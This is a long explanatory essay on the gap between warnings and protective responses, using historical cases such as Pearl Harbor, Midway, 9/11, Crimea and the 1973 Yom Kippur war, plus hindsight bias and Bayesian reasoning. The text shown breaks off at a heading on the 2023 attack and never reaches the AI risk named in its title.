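# The gap between warning and response in surprise attacks, disasters and AI risk

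## What the gap between warning and response is

Most of the major wars that broke out between 1939 and the late 1970s began with a surprise attack, and in most cases the victims already had substantial evidence that the attack was coming. Betts concluded in *Surprise Attack*, from the mid-twentieth-century cases, that such attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give any. Researchers studying genocide, famine and natural disasters have often found likewise that a warning reached people who could act on it, but they did not act in time.

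Researchers use the term "warning-response gap" for the failure to take timely protective action after a warning has reached people able to take it. A sign of danger, such as troops massing on a border, becomes a warning only once someone has told someone else what it may mean. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, want this distinction drawn more clearly. The action has to be timely because defences take time to prepare. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, describes a point after which a warning loses value even if it reaches the right people, and the last-minute messages to Pearl Harbor in December 1941 may have come after that point. Protective action includes reducing the harm from an event as well as preventing it.

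The term began in the study of war and has since spread to other fields. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, critics accused leaders in the United States and Britain of recklessly ignoring warnings. *Warning about Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020), a post on the peace and security blog PeaceLab, drew parallels with failures to prevent mass atrocities.

### The chain from danger to protection

Protecting people from a danger takes six steps. Someone detects signs of the danger, interprets them as a threat, and communicates this to people who can act. Those people then take in the warning (reception), choose a response (decision) and carry it out (action). The gap between warning and response lies in the last three steps. If an earlier step fails, the people who could act were never warned, so they cannot have failed to respond to a warning.

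Ikani describes a failure of the earlier kind, in communicating the warning. In 2015 American intelligence agencies knew that hackers linked to Russian intelligence were inside the network of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party. That September an FBI agent phoned the committee to brief its cybersecurity team, but it had none, so the operator transferred the call to a general help desk. In a later call the agent gave the warning to an employee, who doubted that the caller worked for the FBI and wrote a short, unalarming memo. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and the next month WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. Most of the lost months fall outside the gap between warning and response, because the agencies had detected and interpreted the threat but had not managed to communicate it.

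The European Union's failure before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 falls within the gap between warning and response, because officials received warnings but dismissed them. The EU's consulate in Sevastopol reported troop movements in January and February, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their colleagues in the Foreign Affairs Council, the highest forum for EU foreign policy. Other officials attributed the warnings to the paranoia of "Russia hawks". *Heed the warning* (Ikani, 2026), a later paper on NATO, found that often only some parts of the chain from warning to response fail while others work well. In the fall of Kabul in 2021, the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the coup in Niger in 2023, the decisive failure was that member states never turned their differing views into a consensus they could act on.

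A chain like this can fail often even when every part is fairly reliable. Six stages have five links between them. Suppose each link holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about one time in three. Making one link perfect raises this only to 0.41, while improving all five to 0.9 raises it to 0.59.

It is doubtful, however, that the links fail independently, and if they don't, the chain's chance of holding could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. If all five links fail on the same occasions, the chain holds 80 per cent of the time. If their failures never coincide, the five failure rates of 0.2 add up to 1 and some link is always broken. In real warning systems, some pressures make failures coincide and others keep them apart. Grabo observes in *Strategic Warning*, an essay on the timing of attacks, that American intelligence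 collected too little on North Korea before June 1950 mainly because officials did not believe it would attack, so disbelief among those who receive warnings weakened detection. Ikani describes trade-offs that work the opposite way, in which analysts who simplify a finding to win a hearing, or shorten their assessment to get it out quickly, may gain attention but lose accuracy. The 0.33 is an illustration of how failures compound, not an estimate of how often warnings succeed.

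### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a broad kind of danger is growing, usually early and without a date or place. Tactical warning is notice of a specific danger, with enough detail about time, place or method to act on directly. Davis (2003), writing for a CIA research centre, compares the problem to protecting a house. The owner cannot always know when a burglar will come, or be sure that one ever will, but lights, locks and an alarm still help. The reason to buy them is a general judgement that the neighbourhood has become more dangerous.

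A country can have the first kind of warning without the second. Grabo's example is Manchuria in 1945. For about seven months the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East. They correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack and that it would be ready at any time after 1 August, but they had no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8 August. A tactical warning doesn't guarantee action either. In May 1940 Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, gave the Dutch a week's notice of the true date of the German invasion. Oster had also passed on earlier dates, which Hitler then postponed, and the Dutch did not even alert their forces.

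Leaders usually ask for more and better strategic warning, but the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl has argued that detailed tactical warning, given to receptive decision-makers, is what prevents attacks. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025) reviews a book of sixteen case studies that Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School published in 2024, and finds none that contradicts Dahl. But one case, which Grønning and Stenslie retell in *Born to Warn*, a KCSI essay about their book, shows that strategic warning can be highly effective when the response is equally broad. Norwegian lawmakers learned that Russia was interested in acquiring sensitive technology by buying companies, and they gave the government wide powers to intervene. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop a Russian attempt to acquire the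 manufacturer Bergen Engines.

These definitions are not settled. When Grabo wrote, the official American military dictionary defined strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", which is closer to what Davis calls tactical warning. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) found so little agreement among American intelligence practitioners and scholars that it recommends phasing out both "strategic warning" and "tactical warning". The terms are still useful for distinguishing a decision-maker's need to prepare for a class of events from the need to stop or escape a particular one.

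### Type A and Type B failure

Grønning and Stenslie treat warning as a shared task in which intelligence services have to detect a threat and alert decision-makers, who then have to respond. In a Type A failure, the warner fails to detect or communicate the threat. The warning-response gap is a Type B failure, in which the decision-maker receives the warning but does not act.

The types are hard to tell apart when a warning arrives but is too vague to act on. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, documents such a case. Between 20 January and 10 September that year, the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's digest for the president, carried more than 40 articles relating to Osama bin Laden. On 2 July the FBI asked federal agencies and local police to "exercise extreme vigilance" but suggested no specific steps. The Brief's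 6 August item, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings but gave no date. Later that month, a report that a senior al-Qaeda figure was considering attacks in the United States included no target, time or method. President Bush told the commission that if advisers had reported a cell in the country, they would have moved to take care of it.

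The type of failure depends on whether one means tactical or strategic warning. Nobody gave a tactical warning of the plot, so at that level the failure was Type A. At the strategic level it was Type B. Davis concludes, even after allowing for hindsight, that intelligence gave a warning and officials received and believed it, but the government still did not take commensurate measures such as tougher screening of air passengers. A single label for the whole episode would leave out one of these failures. Ikani instead grades the analysis, the communication and the political reception separately, each on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure. On that scale a vague warning counts as a significant failure of analysis, whatever its recipients do.

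Vagueness is also only a partial excuse for inaction. In June 2001, after reports that gave neither the target nor the day of an attack, the American military raised the protection of its troops in six countries to the highest level, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed. Most of the reporting pointed overseas, which gave these commanders an advantage. But they also had measures they could take against an unspecified attack, whereas the advisories inside the United States mostly called for watchfulness.

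Scholars also disagree about how hard a warner must try to persuade before responsibility passes to the decision-maker. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, reportedly complained, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Grønning and Stenslie imply that intelligence services have only a limited duty to persuade. Meyer, De Franco and Otto focus on persuasion and ask under what conditions a warning changes policymakers' minds and moves them to act. Meyer and Otto had earlier objected that writers on the gap treat political will as the crucial variable and assume there is nothing wrong with the warnings themselves. The objection is fair, but it applies less well to 2001 if Davis is right that the officials already believed the warnings.

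### George and Holl on receptivity

The political scientist Alexander George and Jane Holl gave the problem its name. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, asked why governments with early notice of a conflict so often let the chance to prevent it go by. Part of their answer concerns receptivity, meaning how ready a decision-maker is to take in a warning and treat it as a reason to act. They name three determinants:

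- the strength of the signal against the background noise of irrelevant or misleading information;
- the observer's expectations;
- the rewards and costs, for the observer, of recognising the signal.

Better collection and analysis can improve the first of these but may not affect the other two. Someone who thinks an attack is almost impossible will read troop movements as an exercise. Admitting that a danger is real also makes a person responsible for acting on it, which may mean spending money, upsetting an ally or abandoning a policy. Borer, Twining and Burkett find in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that American intelligence produced unambiguous warning of both the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence leaders did not widely recognise it, because they were pursuing other and sometimes contradictory policies.

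All three determinants worked against the warnings about Crimea, so the case cannot show which mattered most. The explicit reports of troop movements came only weeks before the annexation. In a poll of 905 international relations scholars on the eve of the intervention, just 14 per cent thought it likely. Italy, Germany, Greece and Cyprus had close ties to Russia, particularly in energy, and long resisted warnings about Russian intentions.

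George and Holl also describe a conflict between the logic of warning and the logic of policy. Warnings are best given early, when there is more time to respond and there are usually more options. But the logic of policy is to put off hard choices, because the evidence is weakest at the start, the money has other uses, and the danger may pass on its own. A leader can therefore have sensible reasons to ask for more evidence each time, and the cheaper options may be gone by the time the evidence is good enough.

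Grabo argues that evidence of a coming military attack does not reliably improve with time, which makes delay harder to defend. The large movements of troops and supplies that outsiders can see often begin weeks or months ahead, while the final steps are easy to conceal, so the last days may bring fewer indications and even an apparent lull. Operations also often start later than planned. In a study Grabo cites of 162 operations with a set date, about 51 per cent began on schedule and about 44 per cent started late.

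### Ignorance and considered inaction

If no one who could act received a warning, the problem was ignorance, and the remedy is better detection or communication. It would be wrong, for example, to blame leaders for being unreceptive to a warning that never got past a help desk.

At the other extreme, decision-makers may hear a warning, take it seriously and decide not to act. Grønning and Stenslie count a conscious, informed decision not to act as a response, and Ikani likewise allows that a receptive leader may dismiss a warning on its substance. The threat may be improbable, or the countermeasure may be worse. American intelligence warned of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people.

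Whether the event happened does not determine whether a case belongs in the gap. In the months before February 2022, American intelligence warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. The Biden administration accepted the warning and took countermeasures, so there was a response, even though Russia still invaded. The Obama administration's handling of Russian interference in the 2016 election is harder to classify. Officials were receptive and sent warnings to Moscow, but a Senate committee found that they debated further courses of action without truly taking one. They knew about the threat but had not weighed the options and chosen restraint, so to that extent the case belongs in the gap. Classifying such cases requires records from before the event, because officials who never made a decision have good reason to say afterwards that they did.

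## Whether the warnings were as clear as they look afterwards

After nearly every surprise attack, investigators find that someone in the government already held intelligence pointing to it. James Wirtz calls this the "first law of intelligence failure", a phrase Erik Dahl takes up in *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), a Belfer Center brief. A surprise is a Type B failure, in which decision-makers had a warning and ignored it, only if people could have picked the warning out from everything else they were reading at the time and it told them enough to act on. Taken at face value, the law makes most surprises look like Type B failures, but it doesn't establish either condition. Scholars have argued for decades about whether past warnings met these conditions, above all over Pearl Harbor.

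### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), still the standard account, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter set out to explain how a government that knew so much about Japan could fail to foresee the attack of 7 December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic code and some of the messages of its agents in American ports. The Navy tracked Japanese warships by their radio traffic, and the embassy in Tokyo and several newspaper correspondents sent good political reports. *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996), from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, quotes Wohlstetter's assessment that the country had never had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy".

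Several of the messages pointed to war. On 5 November codebreakers read an order from Tokyo telling the Japanese embassy to have any agreement with the United States ready to sign by the 25th, as Persico recounts in *Catastrophe or Conspiracy*. On 25 November President Roosevelt told advisers that Japan might attack as early as the following Monday, according to the secretary of war's diary, quoted in Prologue Magazine. Two days later the Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" telling them to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days. The Navy also learned that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign that a country is about to abandon its embassies.

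None of these messages mentioned Hawaii. The war warning listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. Regan Copple, citing Wohlstetter's book, writes in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) that Navy analysts in Hawaii expected an assault on British Malaya. In one decoded message, sent on 24 September, Tokyo did ask its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. After the attack this looked like target selection. At the time, Japanese agents were also reporting on ships at Manila, Panama and the American west coast, and most officers in Washington took the request for routine espionage.

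Wohlstetter called the relevant clues "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading material around them "noise". The noise in 1941 had several sources. Earlier alerts had come to nothing and dulled people's reactions. Commanders in Hawaii feared sabotage, and many officials thought Japan would attack Siberia. The Japanese also sent false radio traffic to hide their fleet's movements. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans lacked the date, a list of targets and, most important, a correct estimate of Japanese "desperation and daring". A tactical warning would have supplied the first two.

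The radar contact on the morning of the attack is harder to excuse as noise. At 7:02 operators on Oahu picked up a large group of aircraft, and the duty officer, Army lieutenant Kermit Tyler, told them to disregard it. He assumed the aircraft were the American B-17 bombers that were due from the mainland that morning. Identifying them correctly would have given the base less than an hour to prepare.

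Another clue was the silence of the Japanese carriers, which the Navy's radio trackers lost after 17 November. The fleet's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, assumed that they were still in home waters. Admiral Kimmel, the fleet commander, did not tell General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that their location was unknown, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) used a Bayesian model, which updates the probability of each possible attack as evidence arrives, and found that the silence carried considerable information. The probability of any particular attack was still fairly low, but they argue that the possible losses were large enough for such reasoning to have helped commanders. Their result weakens the claim that nobody could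 have separated signal from noise, although they knew in hindsight which clue was worth modelling.

### Hindsight bias and the study of disasters

The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* quotes an official inquiry's finding that, with more imagination, "someone should have concluded" that Pearl Harbor was a likely target. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district in Hawaii, had written to Navy leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor. But this was a strategic warning, without a date, and it was eleven months old when the attack came. People who know the outcome are bad at judging whether the warning's readers should have given it more weight than other predictions.

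The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. Participants read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible endings. Fischhoff didn't tell one group the outcome, and he told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

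People who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, and people who believed the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Estimates for the other endings rose in the same way, from 21 to 38 per cent for a Gurkha victory, from 32 to 48 for a stalemate without a peace settlement, and from 12 to 27 for a stalemate with one. Knowing the supposed outcome also changed which facts in the passage people thought relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still rated the reported ending as more likely. An investigator therefore can't remove the bias just by deciding to ignore what happened.

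The shifts were between about 15 and 23 percentage points, among people reading about an obscure war. That is enough to make a reasonable misjudgement look like negligence, but it does not show that every warning was unclear. If officials wrote before an attack that they expected it, that record is not a product of hindsight.

Studying only disasters creates a separate problem, which careful reading of the documents does not fix. Suppose that 10 of 110 tense situations end in an attack. Warnings precede 9 of the 10 attacks, but they also occur in 90 of the 100 situations without one. Someone who studied only the attacks would see what looks like a damning record, and would miss that warnings were just as common when no attack came.

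| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 99 | 11 | 110 |

Of the 99 situations in which a leader received a warning, 9 ended in attack, a chance of about 9 per cent. Attacks occurred in 10 of all 110 situations, which is also about 9 per cent, so a warning did not change the leader's estimate of the risk. If warnings had preceded only 9 of the 100 quiet situations, 9 of the 18 warnings would have been followed by an attack, a chance of 50 per cent. A historian who studied only the ten attacks would find the same nine warnings in both cases and could not tell the cases apart.

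Nobody has filled in the "no attack" row for real governments. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) examines two failures, the American misreadings of Iran before 1979 and of Iraq's weapons programmes before 2003. Jervis accepts this limit, since studying only failures cannot show whether the same errors also occur in successes. Jervis also thinks that critics often infer faulty reasoning from a wrong answer, when that answer may have been the best inference from the evidence. Case studies can show where a report went and who discounted it, and some allow comparisons within a single case, but they cannot show how often warnings deserve to be believed.

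### Dahl's comparison with successes

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, tries to avoid the problem of hindsight by comparing failures with successes. Dahl finds that the warnings before failed defences were usually strategic and that precise tactical warning was missing. Successful prevention required both precise warning and receptive leaders. On this account, more exact information would have helped more than greater imagination or better analysis.

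The main comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. By the spring of 1942 Station Hypo, the Navy's codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor under Commander Joseph Rochefort, could read a small part of the traffic in the main Japanese naval code. *The Battle of Midway* (Station HYPO, 2025) describes how the analysts reconstructed the Japanese map grid and concluded that "AF", the target of a coming operation, was Midway. According to War on the Rocks, the new fleet commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, approved a trick to check this. The garrison at Midway reported in an uncoded message that its water evaporators had broken down, and the Americans soon intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water.

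The warning was still open to dispute. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) describes a rival group of naval intelligence officers who disagreed with Rochefort's team. Supporters of the Midway forecast argued that if the Navy prepared for 3 June and nothing happened, it would look silly but its ships could refuel and return to station, whereas being unprepared for a real attack would mean another Pearl Harbor. Nimitz backed Rochefort. One carrier force returned from the South Pacific and sailed for Midway on 28 May, and a second joined it on 2 June after hurried repairs to the carrier *Yorktown*. The Japanese did not learn that they faced more than the island's own aircraft until American carrier planes hit them.

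Both of Dahl's conditions changed between the two battles, so comparing the battles cannot show how much each condition contributed. The Navy had better information in 1942, and Pearl Harbor had made its commanders more willing to listen. A smaller episode between the battles helps to separate the two conditions. START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure* reports a talk in which Dahl described Operation K, a Japanese raid on Honolulu a few months after Pearl Harbor. Rochefort had put the clues together and warned of a possible operation, but he had not fully broken the code and could not be sure. The commanders replied that there were no indications of an attack, and two aircraft then bombed the city without causing harm. The commanders could hardly have thought a raid impossible so soon after Pearl Harbor. The episode suggests that receptivity depends partly on the quality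 of the evidence, though it is a single case.

Reviewers of the book disagree about what Dahl found at Pearl Harbor. In Air & Space Power Journal, Herman Reinhold reads him as arguing that tactical intelligence was lacking and that leaders also responded poorly. In Strategic Studies Quarterly, Jamie Sculerati reads him as arguing that information was available before both battles and that the main difference was receptivity. Reinhold's reading fits Dahl's general thesis better. The word "actionable" may add to the confusion, because it is easy to label a warning actionable or vague according to whether anyone acted on it. Dahl's thesis is informative only if precision is judged by what the warning contained, such as a place, a date, a method or a name.

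Reinhold also finds the nine shorter cases in the book cursory and too centred on the United States. It is unclear, for instance, how US leaders could have prevented the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, however receptive they had been to warnings.

Foiled terrorist plots offer many more successes to study. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets since 1987. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders thwarted 128 of them, 15 failed in the attempt, the plotters called off 9, and the cause of failure was unclear for the other 24. Of the 89 thwarted domestic plots, 66 involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public, and only 11 involved intercepted communications. In the 2007 Fort Dix plot, a shop clerk alerted the authorities after seeing a video that the plotters wanted copied, and the FBI placed two informants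 in the group.

These figures support Dahl's view that exact, local information stops plots, but they cover only plots that failed, just as a study of disasters covers only cases where prevention failed. Dahl acknowledges that informants may have been just as common in plots that succeeded. Some of the 176 plots might never have become attacks anyway. The six men from Lackawanna, New York, had attended an al-Qaeda training camp but were not planning anything when the FBI arrested them in 2002. A later project by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, has a better design because it compares completed attacks with failed and foiled ones.

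Two cases in New York come closer to a fair test. In 1993 the FBI and other agencies failed to stop the first bombing of the World Trade Center. A few months later the FBI had an informant inside a group that planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels, and it arrested the men while they were mixing explosives. The agencies had not been reorganised in between. Dahl thinks the first attack pushed investigators to look for similar groups and made senior officials listen to what they found.

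### The August 2001 brief

The 9/11 Commission blamed the success of the attacks of 11 September 2001 on a failure of imagination and on agencies that did not share what they knew. Dahl disagrees and thinks the information that could have stopped the plot was probably never collected.

Critics most often cite the President's Daily Brief of 6 August 2001. A reader who knows about the attacks notices its words about hijackings. In the brief, CIA analysts also mentioned a report from 1998, which they had been unable to corroborate, that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft to win the release of a jailed cleric. That would have been a familiar kind of hijacking, with hostages and demands. The analysts added that the FBI had about 70 investigations related to bin Laden under way, which could have reassured a reader as easily as alarmed one. The Federal Aviation Administration had also received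 a warning that terrorists might use airliners as bombs, but Dahl says officials there were unconvinced without solid evidence.

None of this would have led anyone to the hijackers or their flights. The brief therefore supports Dahl on whether the government could have stopped this particular plot. It does much less to answer Davis's complaint that officials who already believed in the threat did not tighten passenger screening, which did not require knowing the flight.

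Sculerati suggests that such warnings also fail because law enforcement officials, who are building cases for court, often set ambiguous material aside, whereas military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information if they trust its source. If so, an admiral might act on a report that a prosecutor would find too vague.

### Gat and Barnea on surprise at the start of a war

Midway was fought during a war, when forces are already on alert. The military historian Azar Gat argues that defenders have a far worse record against the opening blow of a war. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Gat, 2024) lists 13 attempts at such a surprise in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. All 13 succeeded, and Gat says the list includes every attempt.

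In most of these cases, the defenders could see the attacker's forces massing but could not tell what the attacker intended. According to Gat, this is because massed forces have several plausible meanings. Stalin saw the German build-up of 1941 partly as pressure in a dispute over eastern Europe and partly as a defensive measure. Kuwait and the United States thought Iraq was bluffing over an oil field, and the Soviet Union presented its preparations against Czechoslovakia as an exercise. Such interpretations are usually right, because most threatening deployments do not end in war.

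Gat rejects closed minds and groupthink as explanations because the outcome was the same in all 13 cases and so never varied with them. This doesn't rule them out, since the outcome would also be the same if either was present in every case.

The record may be less complete than it looks. An attacker who sees the defender mobilise can wait, and then no attack goes on the list. Gat considers this objection and replies that success in every attempt is still astonishing, but a very high success rate would be unsurprising if attackers go ahead only when they expect to achieve surprise. Pakistan's air strikes on Indian airfields in December 1971 also look like a failure missing from the list, because India had sheltered its aircraft and lost few of them, although Indian troops were already fighting in East Pakistan. Thirteen is also a small sample. If surprise succeeded only 80 per cent of the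 time, all 13 attacks would still succeed about one time in 18.

Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, objects that Gat makes surprise seem inevitable, and offers cases in which warnings worked. Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, predicted the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead, and Israel stockpiled oil. Israel's internal security service warned of a plot by Jewish extremists to destroy the al-Aqsa Mosque. These are real successes, but neither involved an attack by one state that opened a war with another, so they are not counterexamples to Gat's list. Barnea also argues that Israel has never carried out the kind of intelligence reform that the United States and Britain have. Gat replies that surprise succeeded however the intelligence services involved were structured. This is a fair reply, since American forces and allies are among the victims on the list.

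Barnea and Gat are closer on what to do. Barnea wants officials to weigh the damage an attack would cause as well as its probability, so that they take precautions against attacks that are unlikely but severe. Gat denies having said that surprise is nearly inevitable, and argues that warnings can partly succeed. In 1973 Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely, but its reports of Syrian forces massing led the army to reinforce the Golan Heights. Gat believes the reinforcements saved the Heights, a partial success that a count of surprises achieved would miss.

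Gat treats Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an exception because American intelligence announced it in advance and gave a date that was off by only two days. Barnea points out that Ukraine's leaders received this warning and disregarded it. A more specific warning is hard to imagine, so vagueness cannot explain every failure to respond.

### Waiting for unambiguous warning

Copple worries that many American officers have concluded from Ukraine that intelligence will always give them clear notice of a war, with enough time for final preparations. In a planning session that Copple attended, officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. In practice the term means an assessment that analysts make with high confidence, which is still a subjective judgement. Copple argues that plans should instead start from ambiguous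 warning, using the adversary's posture and readiness for war.

The economist Thomas Schelling similarly wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that people cannot respond to a crisis until they are sure it is one, and by then it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Copple thinks Kimmel and Short had ample warning and waited for more.

The argument against waiting is sound where a partial response is available, as it was on the Golan. It is weaker as a general rule because Copple's two main cases, Pearl Harbor and Israel in 1973, were both disasters. The article does not cover ambiguous warnings that turned out to be false alarms, or the downsides of acting on them.

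The first law of intelligence failure holds only in a narrower form. Governments have usually had strategic warning of the attacks that surprised them, but much less often tactical warning. Strategic warnings are also common when no attack follows, so finding them in the files is not evidence of negligence. A charge of failing to respond is strongest where officials believed the warning at the time and could have taken a useful precaution without the missing details, or where they had the details and still did not act.

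Wohlstetter's account of the Philippines belongs to the last group. American commanders in Manila learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck them. They knew that the war had begun and who the enemy was, but they were slow to act because they thought an immediate air attack was impossible. They reasoned correctly that all six of Japan's large carriers were busy at Hawaii, but American intelligence had wrongly concluded that the Zero fighter could not reach the Philippines from Formosa.

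## How settled beliefs discount a warning: Israel in 1973 and 2023

The American commanders in Manila gave more weight to a settled belief than to the news that war had begun. Israel's army and intelligence services made a similar mistake in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked, and again on 7 October 2023, when the Palestinian group Hamas attacked from Gaza. Both times they had detailed evidence of a coming attack, but officers who were sure that the adversary did not want a war found a harmless explanation for the evidence.

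### When a belief should outweigh a warning

Trusting a belief over contrary evidence can be reasonable. Suppose an analyst sees a sign that is ten times as likely if the enemy is about to attack as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the sign should raise the odds of an attack tenfold. An analyst who began by putting the chance of an attack at 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) should raise it to about 71 per cent, while one who began at 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99) should raise it only to about 9 per cent. For the first analyst to consider an attack more likely than not, the evidence has to favour it by more than 4 to 1, and for the second, by more than 99 to 1.

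A firm belief therefore raises the standard of proof, which is reasonable if the belief itself rests on good evidence. It becomes unreasonable when the analyst counts the belief twice, first by starting from low odds of an attack and then by deciding that a warning sign means little because an attack is so unlikely.

Analysts can also go wrong by judging signs one at a time. Five independent signs, each three times as likely before an attack as at other times, together multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises a 1 per cent chance to about 71 per cent. One sign alone raises it only to about 3 per cent, and an analyst who goes back to 1 per cent after each sign will never become alarmed. But if a military exercise would produce all five signs, together they may be little stronger as evidence than one, which is why exercises are such good cover for attacks.

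Beliefs also go out of date, and an analyst who uses an old belief to explain away every report of a change will be slow to notice that the belief no longer holds. Precautions can be justified even when an attack is unlikely; a 9 per cent chance of an invasion may be enough reason to cancel weekend leave.

### The Israeli "concept" in 1973

Before the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence directorate, known as Aman, relied on what Israelis later called "the concept". It had two premises:

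- Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and neutralise the Israeli air force;
- Syria would not start a major war without Egypt.

The concept was well founded at first. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Nasser, was spying for the Mossad, and his material showed that Egypt's leaders had set this condition. No war came in 1971 or 1972, and Aman's standing rose when an Israeli alert in the spring of 1973 also passed without war. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat had told his generals that Egypt would fight a limited war with the weapons it had. The Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph argues that reports of this change reached Israel, but that Aman's head, Major General Eli Zeira, kept to the old premise.

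Analysts assumed that Syria's decision depended on Egypt's, so they gave little weight to evidence about Syria while they felt sure about Egypt. The main warnings came in the last two weeks before the war.

| Date in 1973 | Warning | How officials explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Syria feared an Israeli strike after losing 12 aircraft in an air battle on 13 September |
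| 1 and 3 October | Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Southern Command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise near the Suez Canal might be cover for a real attack | His superior held the papers back, because headquarters had already judged that it was an exercise |
| 4–5 October | The Soviet Union began flying home the families of its advisers in Egypt and Syria | The Soviets had quarrelled with their hosts, or feared an Israeli attack |
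| 5 October | Air photographs showed an unprecedented build-up of Egyptian artillery along the canal | It was part of the exercise, or a defensive precaution |
| Night of 5–6 October | Marwan told the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, that war would begin the next day | Meir and the army's chief of staff took it seriously, but Marwan had the hour wrong |

In an assessment on 5 October, Aman's analysts acknowledged that the Egyptian deployment looked offensive. They still called the probability of war low because, as far as they knew, Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces. This was the double counting described above. The deployment was itself evidence that Egypt's view had changed, but the analysts discounted that evidence because they already believed the view was unchanged.

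Marwan's message was a tactical warning, and Israel responded to it. On the morning of 6 October Meir approved a large call-up of reservists but refused a pre-emptive air strike, partly because she feared losing American support. Marwan had said the attack would come at sunset, but it came at about 2 p.m., before most reservists had reached the front. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

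### The Agranat Commission and its critics

In November 1973 the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The commission reported the following April that Aman had received plenty of warning signs and misread them. It blamed stubborn adherence to the concept, and it blamed Zeira for promising the army, without good grounds, that he could always give enough notice to mobilise the reserves. Most of Israel's fighting strength was in the reserves, so the promise let the army keep only a thin force on the canal.

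The commission recommended removing Zeira, the chief of staff David Elazar and several other officers. It found that Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, were not directly responsible. Elazar protested that Dayan had seen the same intelligence, and much of the public agreed that the officers had taken the blame for the politicians. Meir resigned that month.

Later disputes concern how widely the concept was shared. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), Bar-Joseph argues that many intelligence officers doubted it, and puts most of the blame on Zeira and the head of Aman's Egyptian desk, who kept the doubts out of the assessments. Siman-Tov's papers fit this account. Bar-Joseph also maintains that Zeira let his superiors think that special listening devices in Egypt were working when he had not switched them on. If so, they were reassured by the lack of warning from devices that were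 off. Zeira denied this and argued instead that Israel was surprised because Marwan was a double agent who had deceived it. Zamir and Bar-Joseph reject that theory. It is hard to see why an agent loyal to Egypt would have given any warning on the eve of the attack.

### Jericho Wall and the warnings of 2023

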